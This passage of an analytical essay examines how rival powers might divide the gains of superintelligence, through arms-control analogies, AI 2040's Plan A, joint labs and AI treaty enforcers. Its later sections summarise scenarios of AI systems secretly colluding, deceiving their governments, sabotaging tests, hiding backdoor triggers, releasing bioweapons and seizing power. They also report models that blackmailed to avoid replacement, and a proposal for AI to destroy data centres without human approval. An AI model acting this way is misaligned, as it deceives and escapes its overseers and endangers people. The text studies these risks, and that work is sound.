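Ikenberry's victors also needed other countries for trade, military bases and soldiers, and a coalition could still have hurt them. A winner with superintelligence might not need other countries for any of this, or have to fear a coalition. Finally, victors build institutions partly because they expect others to catch up and want an order that will protect them when that happens. A power with a decisive strategic advantage could keep its position indefinitely, so it would not need that protection.

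## Keeping both sides able to hurt each other

A promise to share is hard to believe because the winner of a race would have little to fear from the loser. The two powers could instead agree to expand in a way that never lets either win. Each would then keep to its share because the other could still punish a breach.

### Growing in step

In Forethought's paper on early agreements, Moorhouse suggests that the two powers grow in proportion, so that each keeps roughly the share of power and resources they first agreed on. If one grew too fast, the other would retaliate, perhaps by building the same number of extra chips. Fearon's gunslingers could not learn to cooperate because the first shot would end the game. By growing in proportion, the two powers would try to prevent either from ever being able to defeat the other with a first strike.

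This works only if each side can see what the other has, no single breach can be decisive, and both are patient enough to care about future cooperation. A simple repeated game shows how patient they would have to be. Suppose two powers share 10 units of benefits a year, 5 each. A power that cheats gets 8 units for a year. Its rival then notices and the deal collapses, leaving each with 2 units a year because they spend the rest on confronting each other. Let δ be the value of a unit next year compared with a unit now. Keeping the deal is worth 5/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 8 + 2δ/(1 − δ), so neither side cheats if

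δ ≥ (8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = 0.5.

A government that values next year at least half as much as this one will therefore keep to the deal. But ending cooperation forever is a harsh response to one breach, and a disastrous one if the evidence was wrong. If the two sides instead confronted each other for two years and then went back to the deal, a government would have to value next year at least 0.62 times as much as this one (δ ≥ 0.62) to keep to it. A single year of confrontation would be too short to deter cheating.

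How patient a government must be to keep to the deal also depends on how quickly its rival would notice cheating, and on the chance that the cheater would by then have a decisive strategic advantage, which would give it all 10 units a year from then on. The figures below show the minimum patience needed, measured as the value a government puts on next year as a percentage of the value it puts on this year.

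| Chance that a breach is decisive | Rival notices after a month | After a year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Under 1% | 50% | 79% |
| 20% | 1% | 68% | 88% |
| 30% | 11% | 83% | 94% |
| 40% | Deal fails | Deal fails | Deal fails |

When inspections are fast and a breach is unlikely to be decisive, governments need almost no patience to keep the deal. Once the chance that a breach would be decisive passes 37.5 percent, no amount of patience is enough, because more patient governments also place more value on ruling the future.

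Moorhouse compares growth in step to the SALT and START treaties, which limited American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear weapons and relied on satellites and inspections to check compliance. A few hidden missiles mattered little when each side had thousands. But the technologies that would let one side pull far ahead in an AI race might be much easier to build up in secret.

News of a breach could take 2.5 million years to travel between galaxies, so the same game would require each side to discount the future by less than 0.00003 percent a year. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) concludes that punishment after the fact cannot work over such distances and proposes sending an AI enforcer with every spacecraft.

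### Why rivals limited their own defences

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) shows that rivals can agree to stay vulnerable. Suppose two powers have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. A defence that could stop 100 warheads would do little against all 1,000, but it could stop the 100 the victim had left, so its owner could strike first without fearing retaliation. The other side would then want more missiles, or might consider striking first itself.

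The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed not to defend their whole territories against long-range missiles. Each could have two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, until a 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site. The Soviets kept theirs around Moscow, while the Americans shut down their site in North Dakota within months of completing it.

In 1983, American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, at a site the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States could safely argue about it for six years because one radar could not protect the Soviet Union from a nuclear attack.

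The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, after giving six months' notice, because it wanted missile defences against countries such as North Korea. Russia announced the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, another arms treaty. In 2018, President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as an answer to American missile defences.

Moorhouse infers that two AI powers might at first want each side to be able to disable the other's systems. Either side would then need a much larger lead before breaking the deal became worthwhile. But an underground data centre with excellent security might look to a rival like preparation for a breakout, even if its owner only wanted to keep out thieves and terrorists.

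### Sabotaging a bid for dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might start with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt.

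The threat of sabotage is easier to believe than the threat of nuclear retaliation in one respect. A country that has already suffered a nuclear attack gains nothing by destroying the attacker's cities, but sabotage could still save a country from defeat. The arrangement also needs no treaty. It would not settle anyone's share, but a power that could not win everything would have more reason to negotiate for a share.

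Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states keep sabotage from turning into war by making clear how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and being more open about their AI projects. It is still disputed whether a trailing country could disable the leader's AI without starting a full-scale war.

A more basic problem is knowing when to act. A commenter under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts AI with nuclear missiles. Radar stations can detect missiles in flight, so each nuclear power knows that the other would see a launch. Evidence of an AI takeoff might instead come from a panel of experts who often disagree.

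Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in a given year that a rival is attempting a breakout. A warning sign appears in 90 percent of real attempts, but also in 10 percent of years without an attempt. When the sign appears, the chance of a real attempt is only about 16 percent. In the earlier example of a frightened rival, State B attacked if it thought the chance of ruin was above 10 percent. If a breakout meant ruin, State B would attack after seeing the sign, and would usually be wrong.

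### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed plan for keeping two AI powers in balance is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the plan, the United States and China would first take joint control of new AI chips. The two countries would require the few companies that design or make these chips to sell only to licensed customers, and would post inspectors in the factories. They would trace older chips through sales records and electricity use.

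The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides could inspect. It calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

AI developers would have to publish their methods and post real-time records online of what their research computers were doing. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Kokotajlo argued that this would work better than monthly inspections. A company could cheat for weeks between visits, or convince a few inspectors that a dangerous training run was harmless safety research. Rival companies and governments reading the records would be harder to fool.

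The two governments would raise the permitted level of AI capability together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. They would also limit chip and robot production and keep AI-run industry in special zones that both could monitor. Without such limits, different growth rates could soon upset the balance. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the American economy grows by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent. If they started equal, the American economy would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years.

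The project uses the term "mutually assured compute destruction" for each side's ability to destroy the other's new data centres. Kokotajlo described two methods, which the countries could use together. In the first, new American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from China, and Chinese chips would need codes from the United States. In the second, the United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in one such as Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize the other's data centres, though their operators would probably destroy the chips first. A seizure should be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at buildings outside Washington.

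Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land rather than as countries with their own interests. When Rodriguez asked whether Canadians would accept such data centres, Kokotajlo said that other countries could host them instead, and that some would want to for the money and influence. That may be true, but a host with influence could also delay a seizure that had to happen within hours.

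The AI 2040 epilogue describes how space is divided after superintelligence arrives. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, people receive claims to distant resources and may trade them for assets on Earth, so the wealthy end up with far more. A tenth of the resources goes to people who behaved altruistically. Comments on *AI 2040 Plan A* mention universal rules against slavery and torture. The epilogue gives shares to individuals, whereas most proposals for a bargain between great powers give them to governments.

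### Disagreements short of destruction

One episode in the scenario shows how the two governments would settle a dispute. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that can keep learning while it works. Chinese regulators think the research is safe, but American regulators want a ban. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. In general, nations in the scenario ban a practice when most of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

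*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that agreements are supposed to replace contests of this kind with a procedure, as the World Trade Organization's dispute-settlement system was meant to do. It doubts that any tie-breaking rule would satisfy both Washington and Beijing. It also warns that a government might threaten to destroy computing power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For example, China might gain from a crisis in which both countries lost their AI chips if its economy depended less on them.

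The AI Futures Project replied that its members had debated how much structure to impose and would accept a better institution if someone proposed one. It thinks transparency and the mutual threat would be a significant improvement even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose. The critic answered that the lack of structure could stop governments from signing at all, because a deal that let a rival cripple their economy would expose them to a definite danger, while the danger from AI is vague and uncertain.

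The criticism is a convincing reason to add a procedure, but a less convincing reason to think none could work. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty set up a commission where American and Soviet officials could discuss suspected breaches. It had no tie-breaking vote and could not force either side to comply, but it gave them a regular way to complain before they considered leaving the treaty. A similar commission for AI would have to work much faster.

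### Would anyone carry out the threat?

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that Plan A would make a breakdown of the deal more dangerous by letting so much computing power accumulate. The world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A cheater could also use the published algorithms that the two governments had banned as too dangerous.

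The other side would have to detect the breach and destroy the chips before the intelligence explosion was over. Meanwhile, the cheater could copy its AI systems elsewhere, disable the kill switches and send troops to protect the data centres. A third power would make this harder. If Europe caught up and put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country could destroy all of them on its own, and China and Europe could then cheat together.

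Davidson worries most that governments would choose not to act. Under nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation. For the same reason, China might leave American data centres alone to avoid losing its own, but the plan needs China to be willing to destroy them. Over time, each side would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, because a cheater could use them to rebuild. By then, this would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Companies would lobby fiercely against it, and Davidson notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to lift export controls on its chips.

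The losses would also be unequal. Under the plan, the United States would have 35 percent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20 percent. Each would also keep some chips in storage, safe from destruction. These would be divided roughly as computing power was before the deal, when the United States had 80 percent and China 8 percent. Mutual destruction would therefore reduce China from more than half of the American level to about a tenth. This would give China a strong reason to tolerate an American breach unless it thought the resulting AI was likely to escape control.

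If neither side carried out the threat, China would be in a much stronger position, because it would have nearly caught up in computing power and would know all the published algorithms. Davidson worries that it might then win the race and establish a global dictatorship. He still has some sympathy for the plan, because he thinks it reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of a Chinese victory.

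### A joint laboratory

Two powers could also stay in balance by owning the best AI together. Goldstein and Salib (2025) note in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that AI models are easy to copy, so if the United States built a better model, it could give China a copy at almost no cost and still have its own. Nuclear disarmament lets countries spend money on other things, but giving up advanced AI would also mean giving up new medicines and economic growth. They therefore think sharing AI is more realistic than giving it up.

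Neither country could trust a promise to share every new model, because the other could keep its best one secret and hand over an inferior version. Goldstein and Salib instead propose merging two leading laboratories, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one that both governments would fund. It would hire the best researchers and have the world's largest supply of computing power. The laboratory would adapt each base model into an American version and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models about equally, since a model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

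An equal division would be a large concession for the United States. If it started with ten times as much computing power as China, as in *AI 2040*, either China would have to gain a great deal or the United States would have to give up nearly half of its chips. The joint laboratory would also need to stay ahead of everyone else. Goldstein and Salib expect its money and talent to keep it ahead, but a government could start a secret project using the joint models and the ideas its researchers brought home. A small improvement to the shared model might then be enough to take the lead. Close contact between the researchers would help expose such a project, though probably not quickly.

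### Renewing the deal in stages

The two powers could reduce the risk of locking in bad terms by agreeing on only part of the future at a time. Forethought's paper gives the example of a deal covering only resources likely to be useful in the next 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end of that period. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also favours making new global arrangements explicitly temporary, to keep options open.

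The main drawback of bargaining in stages is that a power that pulls ahead during one stage can demand more in the next. Moorhouse notes that this would remove much of the protection that made the early bargain valuable. The two sides could also race for advantage before each renewal. Suppose the next stage will divide 100 units in proportion to what each side has spent on its bargaining position. If both value resources linearly, each will spend 25 units. They will still split the 100 evenly, but they will have spent 50 units between them on the contest.

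A rule that the old shares continue unless both sides agree to change them would remove most of this incentive. But it would make the arrangement less temporary, since whoever benefited from the old shares could refuse to negotiate, and it would not restrain a power that expected to gain a decisive advantage before the talks.

Whether rivals renew a nuclear treaty depends a lot on their relations at the time. New START took effect in 2011 with a ten-year term, and the United States and Russia extended it for five years two days before it was due to expire. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Both sides still had enough nuclear weapons to deter each other, but if an AI agreement lapsed in the same way, the next race might be over before they could negotiate another.

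### When one side makes a secret breakthrough

None of these arrangements would protect a rival from a breakthrough that brought a decisive advantage before anyone noticed. Growth in step would fail because one breach would be enough to win. A joint laboratory would leave the other side with an outdated model, and under staged renegotiation there would be nothing left to renegotiate at the next stage. Sabotage would still be possible if a spy discovered the project in time, and the saboteur would not have to give up its own data centres. But the project might be at a hidden site, or copies of its AI might be stored in several places.

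The plan in *AI 2040* works better if rapid progress requires a lot of computing power, because most of the world's chips would be monitored. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's leading companies to do so in a few months, which would make the present race even more dangerous. That is a good reason to prefer the plan to an unrestricted race, but it does not show that the plan would be stable. A secret method that used chips 67 times as efficiently would let a project with 1.5 percent of the world's chips match all the others combined.

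If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, the losing side might keep its homeland even after a secret breakthrough, but probably not its share of space. Of the arrangements here, observed data centres with a low limit on total computing power seem most likely to last, because the limit would slow an intelligence explosion and give the other side more time to respond.

Davidson leans towards limiting the growth of computing power and letting AI improve through better software instead. Governments could allow more chips later if the limit proved too restrictive, whereas it would be very hard to make them destroy valuable data centres they had already built. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and AI that improves by using more computing power may be easier to keep safe. If governments do let computing power grow, Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems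 should destroy a cheater's data centres without waiting for human approval.

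## Treaties enforced by AI systems

An enforcer is a body or system that can detect and punish breaches of an agreement. People can sign contracts with strangers because courts and police will act against whoever breaks them. States have sometimes created an enforcer over themselves, as when the American states gave military power to a new federal government. But no institution has ever had both the trust of rival great powers and enough force to restrain them. AI systems would fill part of this role if, as Davidson suggests, they destroyed a cheater's data centres without waiting for permission.

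### Why AI might succeed where institutions have failed

An AI enforcer might remove both obstacles to a settlement that Fearon identified, hidden strength and promises that nobody can trust. Each side could show the AI its military secrets, and the AI would tell the other side only whether particular claims were true. It could also control weapons and use them against whoever broke the agreement. A human institution cannot guarantee that it will follow the same rules forever, because people can bribe, threaten or replace its staff.

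For this to work, AI systems must be able to construct a deal, leaders must trust them enough to accept it, and the deal must be better than the alternative.

AI systems can construct a deal even when the two sides have opposed goals. If only one side can get its way, they could draw lots, as in Powell's example of the holy city, with odds weighted by strength. The exception is when one side values its rival's losses for their own sake. Showing each side that the enforcer will do what they agreed is harder. To help with this, the two powers could train a new system together, inspect each other's systems, or divide a model's weights so that neither could run it alone. They might not need certainty, since many human treaties have worked even though neither side could be sure of the other's intentions.

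The argument that leaders will trust such a system is largely that they will be used to relying on AI. By then, AI may run much of each country's army and economy, and the same systems would be recommending the deal. This is the weakest premise, because a system can do its daily work well for years and still seize power when it gets the chance. Leaders would also have to trust an enforcer that their rival had helped to build. Forethought leans optimistic about enforcing a deal but warns that the most promising methods might seem too strange or untested to the people in charge.

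The claim that a deal would beat the alternative is stronger. In Moorhouse's example of an even race for 10,000 units, suppose an enforcer would either deliver 5,000 units to each power or fail and leave each with 1. A power with logarithmic values would prefer the enforcer to racing as long as the chance of failure was no more than 46 percent. With square-root values, the limit is 29 percent. If failure were as much worse than losing the race as winning is better than losing, the logarithmic limit would fall to 22 percent. Two frightened governments might therefore accept an enforcer that engineers would consider unsafe. But if they could also slow down together, as in *AI 2040*, they should compare the enforcer with that.

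The powers could reach agreement in stages. They might first let AI count chips, then let it control missile defences, and eventually give it most of their weapons. If they found terms that suited both, each might prefer to make them permanent so that nobody could challenge its share later. Military power would then have a single holder, as it would if one side had won the race, but the AI holding it would follow a treaty that both sides had negotiated.

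### Three designs for an enforcer

In one design, each power binds its own AI systems to the treaty. Forethought compares this to Dead Hand, a Soviet system for launching a nuclear counterattack even if the country's leaders were dead. AI could be more precise, answering a small breach with a small penalty. It could also punish its own side, for example by shutting down the country's data centres if the government broke the treaty. This would be a foreclosure guarantee if it removed the government's ability to crush its rival.

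The rival would have to check that the government's AI followed the agreed rules, that it controlled enough weapons or computing power to matter, and that nobody could alter or replace it later. If the government cheated, its own AI should refuse to help and then impose the penalty. But the government would still control the buildings that house the AI, and might cut the power or retrain it before it could respond, in which case the rival's AI would have to retaliate.

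Davidson worried that governments might choose not to act. Automatic retaliation would solve that problem, but it would also make false alarms more dangerous. In the earlier example of a warning sign, only about 16 percent of warnings were real. For 90 percent of them to be real, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 10 percent to about 0.2 percent. An enforcer could tolerate more false alarms if it responded to weak evidence with an inspection and saved destruction for strong evidence.

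The two powers could instead build an enforcer together and equip it with its own weapons. Forethought describes an impartial military, run by AI, that could deter either side from breaking the deal. Both powers would have to check its training data, code and chips, and the factories that supplied it. If one side cheated, the enforcer would join the other side against it.

The enforcer would not need to be stronger than either power. Suppose military strength simply adds up, and the stronger power has S units of force, the weaker has W and the enforcer has E. The enforcer and the weaker power can together defeat the stronger one if

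E > S − W.

The weaker power is safe from the enforcer acting alone if the enforcer's force, E, is less than the weaker power's force, W. If the two powers have 60 and 40 units, an enforcer with 30 meets both conditions, because it has less force than the weaker power but the two together have more than the stronger. Once the stronger power has twice as much force as the weaker, no enforcer can meet both. Surprise can matter more than numbers in real wars, but the example shows why an enforcer would work best between powers that were already fairly equal.

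A human world police force has never been feasible, partly because rivals would compete to control any force strong enough to do the job. Forethought thinks this problem might matter less with an AI force, because the two sides of a treaty could design its motives together and make them tamper-proof. Anyone who wanted to capture the enforcer would then try to influence its designers.

The powers could also merge some of their functions, so that each depended on the other. France, West Germany and four neighbours began to pool their coal and steel industries in the 1950s, partly to make another war between them impossible, and the European Union later merged many more functions. The United States and China might divide up chipmaking so that neither could make advanced chips alone. Inspectors would then have to look for secret duplicate factories, which should be easier than judging an AI's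 motives.

If one side cheated, both would lose what they had shared. This mutual vulnerability could deter cheating for as long as the shared function was hard to replace, but superintelligence might make it much easier to replace. A merger can also end without anyone cheating, as when Britain left the European Union in 2020.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) gives the most detailed account of binding a country's own AI systems to a treaty. A treaty-following agent carries out its government's instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. Suppose a government tells an agent to buy 10,000 chips for a weather centre, and a treaty limits the computing power available for training AI. The agent would first find the relevant rule and consider whether it covers weather centres. If the text was unclear, the agent could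 consult other international law or rulings by the treaty's panel. It would then estimate the chance that the purchase would breach the treaty, and refuse if that chance was higher than the treaty allowed.

If an agent could take any action with up to a 5 percent chance of being a breach, 1,000 actions at that limit would lead to about 50 breaches. A government could also look for loopholes by sending thousands of slightly different requests. Careful legal reasoning before every action would take a lot of resources, so Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents might consult records of similar cases and save a full analysis for doubtful ones.

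The proposal also addresses a danger of obedient AI. Maas and Olasunkanmi call agents "henchmen" if they break the law whenever they think it would help their government, even without orders. Other countries could not tell whether the government had ordered the breach, so they might assume it had. A government that meant to keep a treaty would then struggle to prove its intent. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, but an obedient AI would have less reason to do either. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

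They propose that international law should treat the actions of a country's AI agents as actions of the country itself. They hope treaty-following agents would reduce the need for intrusive inspections and make it harder for a leading country to go back on a promise to share the benefits of AI. But someone would still have to check that the country used only treaty-following agents and that nobody had changed them. These agents could make cheating harder, but an agent that refuses to break a treaty doesn't by itself stop people or other AI systems from breaking it, or punish them if they do.

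### How long an agreement could last

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), on Forethought's website, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Human institutions drift because each generation interprets the rules differently. An institution run by AI could store exact copies of its original systems and consult them whenever a new situation made the rules unclear. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, little could remove it.

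Comparing copies is very effective against random errors. Suppose each copy of a treaty has an independent 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted before the next check. With three copies, the chance that most of them are corrupted is about 0.03 percent. With eleven copies, it is less than one in two billion. But copying gives no protection against a mistake in the original, so an enforcer that misunderstood what the two powers wanted could preserve that misunderstanding just as reliably.

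Such an enforcer would also have to be extremely dependable. With a 1 percent chance of failure each year, it would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, it would need an average annual risk of failure of about one in ten million.

Durability is most valuable in distant space, where news of a breach may arrive too late for anyone to punish it. On Earth, the powers might prefer an enforcer that accepts any change they both approve. For private deals, Forethought also suggests a clause that cancels the deal if a wiser future AI finds that the parties misjudged it when they made it. If states adopted a similar clause, their choice of judge would matter almost as much as the original terms.

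### What inspections can reveal

Critics of AI enforcers can point out that someone can have a model's weights without knowing how it will behave. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can be sure how an AI would act in situations unlike those in its training. Their treaty therefore relies mainly on checking hardware and what people do with it. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Inspectors would still have to estimate how much computing each data centre was doing, but they would not have to judge an AI's intentions.

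A model's explanations of its own behaviour may not help much either. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe research by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, who asked language models about customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they think the law requires it. The models correctly described how to identify such rules and gave plausible answers. But when the researchers asked how the models had reached those answers, they found that the models had done something closer to a general literature search instead of using the method they described, and had included unsuitable sources such as reports by non-profit groups.

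Testing can find faults that inspections miss, but it cannot easily show that dangerous faults are very rare. If an enforcer completes 3 million independent tests without breaking a rule, its makers can be 95 percent confident that its breach rate in similar cases is below one in a million. An enforcer that made 10 million important decisions a year could still commit up to about ten breaches annually. Real cases might also differ from the tests. Some models have behaved differently when they detected an evaluation, and no test can fully reproduce a chance to take over the world.

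Supporters of AI enforcers reply that treaties need only enough verification to make both sides better off. This is a good reply if an occasional failure is harmless or people can correct it, but a much weaker one if the enforcer controls more weapons than anyone else and its first serious failure could be permanent.

Sabotage is another problem for a system that two rivals train together. Either side could hide a trigger that would make the enforcer obey its orders in a crisis. Joint construction offers some protection, because each side would have a strong reason to look for the other's triggers and could build its own testing tools. But a side with better AI might hide a trigger that its rival could not find. Both sides might also use AI systems with goals of their own, which could hide a trigger that served neither country.

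### Putting the enforcer in charge before power shifts

The best time to bargain may come before a reliable enforcer exists. In Moorhouse's model, the powers have most to gain from a deal while the race is still close. But Forethought points out that the tools for monitoring and enforcing a deal will be relatively untested early in an intelligence explosion. If the powers wait for better tools, one side may win first. Critics also worry that rising stakes could lead to war before AI makes the powers better at cooperating.

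*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a way to make the change gradually. The United States and China design a new AI to enforce their treaty, then replace their chips with ones that can run only treaty-abiding AI. If a country breaks the deal after replacing 30 percent of its systems, it has to fight that 30 percent as well as everything its rival has.

Suppose strength is proportional to the number of systems on each side. Two equal powers start with 100 units each, so a country that breaks the deal at 30 percent has 70 units against 130. A power that is s times as strong as its rival can no longer win by breaking the deal once it has replaced more than

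(s − 1) / (2s)

of its systems. That is a third if it is three times as strong, and 45 percent if it is ten times as strong. Beyond half, no advantage is large enough. In theory, this is a neat solution to the commitment problem, because each side loses the ability to break its promise as it carries out the treaty. But it works only if the new systems really would fight their own government, and a stronger power could still win by breaking the deal early.

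The powers would also have to wait for enough new chips to be made. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a 2026 follow-up to *AI 2027*, this takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train new AI. They hope that secret data centres hold less than 5 percent of the world's total. People can check these measures without trusting AI, but the measures severely disrupt the economy.

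### When AI systems bargain for themselves

*AI 2027* has two endings, and in both of them rival AI systems negotiate a treaty between the United States and China and design its enforcer. In the ending where the race continues, neither country's AI shares its government's goals, though both governments trust their systems. By 2029, the two countries have built huge arsenals and agree to stop. Both replace their AI with Consensus-1, which combines the goals of the two AI systems that designed it, though the governments believe its goal is for Americans and Chinese alike to flourish. In 2030, Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that kill nearly everyone.

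In the other ending, an American company slows down long enough to build Safer-4, an AI that does what its makers want. China's DeepCent-2 is not loyal to its makers. In July 2028 it secretly contacts Safer-4, and the two agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. DeepCent-2 also agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more of those resources. The systems then write a more attractive treaty for the public. Safer-4 tells the White House about the whole arrangement, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty. Consensus-1 enforces the secret one, and the Communist Party loses power in 2030.

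The enforcer in this second ending works as its designers intended, so engineering it better would not have saved the Chinese government. The government had trusted its own negotiator, DeepCent-2, to describe the agreement honestly. Earlier, American diplomats offer China tests that could expose DeepCent-2. China runs them in its own data centres and finds nothing wrong. But DeepCent-2 may have been in charge of security there, so it could have sabotaged the tests.

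In the 2026 follow-up, one AI serves the United States and two others pursue their own goals. Those two together get three quarters of space, more than their strength would justify, because they are more willing to risk a war than the American AI, which cares about the deaths it would cause. The author was surprised that the story also ended with a version of Consensus-1, but this is not independent evidence that such a deal is likely, because the author borrowed the idea from *AI 2027* and worked with some of the same people.

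In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen finds the cooperation between the rival systems in the original scenario implausible, because one is much more powerful than the other and negotiation would be difficult. Gatlen also expects that an advanced AI might hesitate to create a successor unless it was sure the successor would share its goals. If Gatlen is right, these difficulties would make AI systems less likely to conspire against people, but they could also prevent the systems from building an enforcer that both governments trust. Methods that let AI systems make binding promises for their governments could also let them make binding promises to each other.

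Governments could reduce this danger by limiting private contact between the negotiating systems and requiring terms simple enough for people to check. They could also use older AI systems, which might be less able to deceive them, to look for hidden agreements. A government that feared it was about to lose the race might abandon these precautions because they would slow the negotiations.

### How reliably AI systems follow rules today

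AI systems are already good at some of the legal work a treaty would require. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, where law students argue an imaginary case before the International Court of Justice. Maas and Olasunkanmi report that the entries scored average to superior, with some scores nearly perfect. The judges praised the arguments' organisation and clarity but found the legal analysis weaker.

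Following rules is a separate skill from interpreting them. Maas and Olasunkanmi also describe tests in which leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement or a change in their goals, often despite direct orders not to. Models have become much more capable since then, but they still sometimes break explicit rules, both in tests and in real use. The 2026 tests of surrogate goals also suggest that how developers give a model a rule matters, since training worked much better than simple instructions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July, still includes checking whether a system works as specified among its subjects for research.

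The designs need very different levels of reliability. A merger of functions depends least on AI, because people can inspect factories and supply chains. Treaty-following agents could be useful even if they made occasional mistakes, as long as the other side could find and correct them. An automatic retaliation system would need to be far more reliable, since one false alarm could destroy much of an economy. A joint army would need to be the most reliable, because there might be no other force able to stop it.

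Governments could begin by letting AI enforcement agents check chip purchases and report possible breaches while people kept control of the weapons. A good record would show that the agents could apply a treaty correctly, but it would be much weaker evidence of how they would behave if they could gain everything by breaking it.

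## Who is left out, and what each power may do with its share

If AI enforcers could protect each side's share almost permanently, they could also protect each government's control over its share from the people who lived there. Two governments would have decided the future for everyone else, at a time when nobody understood much about what they were dividing.

### A dictator with an enforceable share

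One objection to *AI 2040: Plan A* is that cooperation with China might give an autocrat part of space forever. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the reachable stars could support roughly 10^35 human lives. If China received 17 percent of these stars, matching its share of the world's population, its rulers could govern more than 10^34 people. Other estimates of the future population are far higher. The objection holds even if most of these people had good lives, because they could not remove their rulers and the other powers would have promised not to interfere.

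Dictatorships have often ended because the ruler died, lost a war or lost the army's support. Spain became a democracy within a few years of Franco's death in 1975. Advanced AI might extend a ruler's life or carry out their instructions after death, and it could replace soldiers who might refuse orders. A treaty that protected the ruler from outside attack would remove another way for the regime to end.

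In Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, each country would probably either put its own values into its AI or let companies and individuals choose. Around 2040, once researchers were very sure that AI was safe, governments would give it the final say over things like nuclear weapons. The American president and China's paramount leader would still make everyday policy. Such a system could stop a coup against an elected government, but it might also protect a ruling party from an uprising. The plan's epilogue gives individuals claims in space, which would help only if an autocrat could not dictate how citizens used them.

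A dictator might use a share of the future well, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that the chance is good. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, they report that a surprising number of people who read the drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what was best and then doing it. But politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask how to achieve their aims, not whether those aims are wrong. A ruler with superintelligent advisers could do the same.

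Wealth might not make rulers much more generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, but they give away about $50 billion a year. A ruler who controlled a galaxy might want more shrines rather than give more away. That would waste the galaxy, but filling it with suffering would be far worse.

### Racing compared with splitting

Refusing to divide space would not keep dictators out of it, because a dictator might win the race. The following calculation is only an illustration and does not come from the published debate. Suppose an American observer cares equally about everyone, wherever they live. The observer values American control of everything at 100 and Chinese control of everything at −20, and thinks half of either would be half as good or bad. If the United States has a 70 percent chance of winning, racing is worth

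0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−20) = 64.

A split that gave the United States 70 percent would also be worth 64, because giving the dictator 30 percent for sure is as bad as a 30 percent chance of the dictator getting everything. An even split would be worth only 40.

Suppose racing also carries a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves nothing of value, and a deal would remove that risk. Racing is then worth about 51, and the observer would accept any American share above 59 percent. An even split beats racing only if racing's risk of catastrophe is above 37.5 percent. If racing carries a 50 percent risk and a deal still carries 15 percent, roughly in line with Kokotajlo's estimates, racing is worth 32 and an even split is worth 34.

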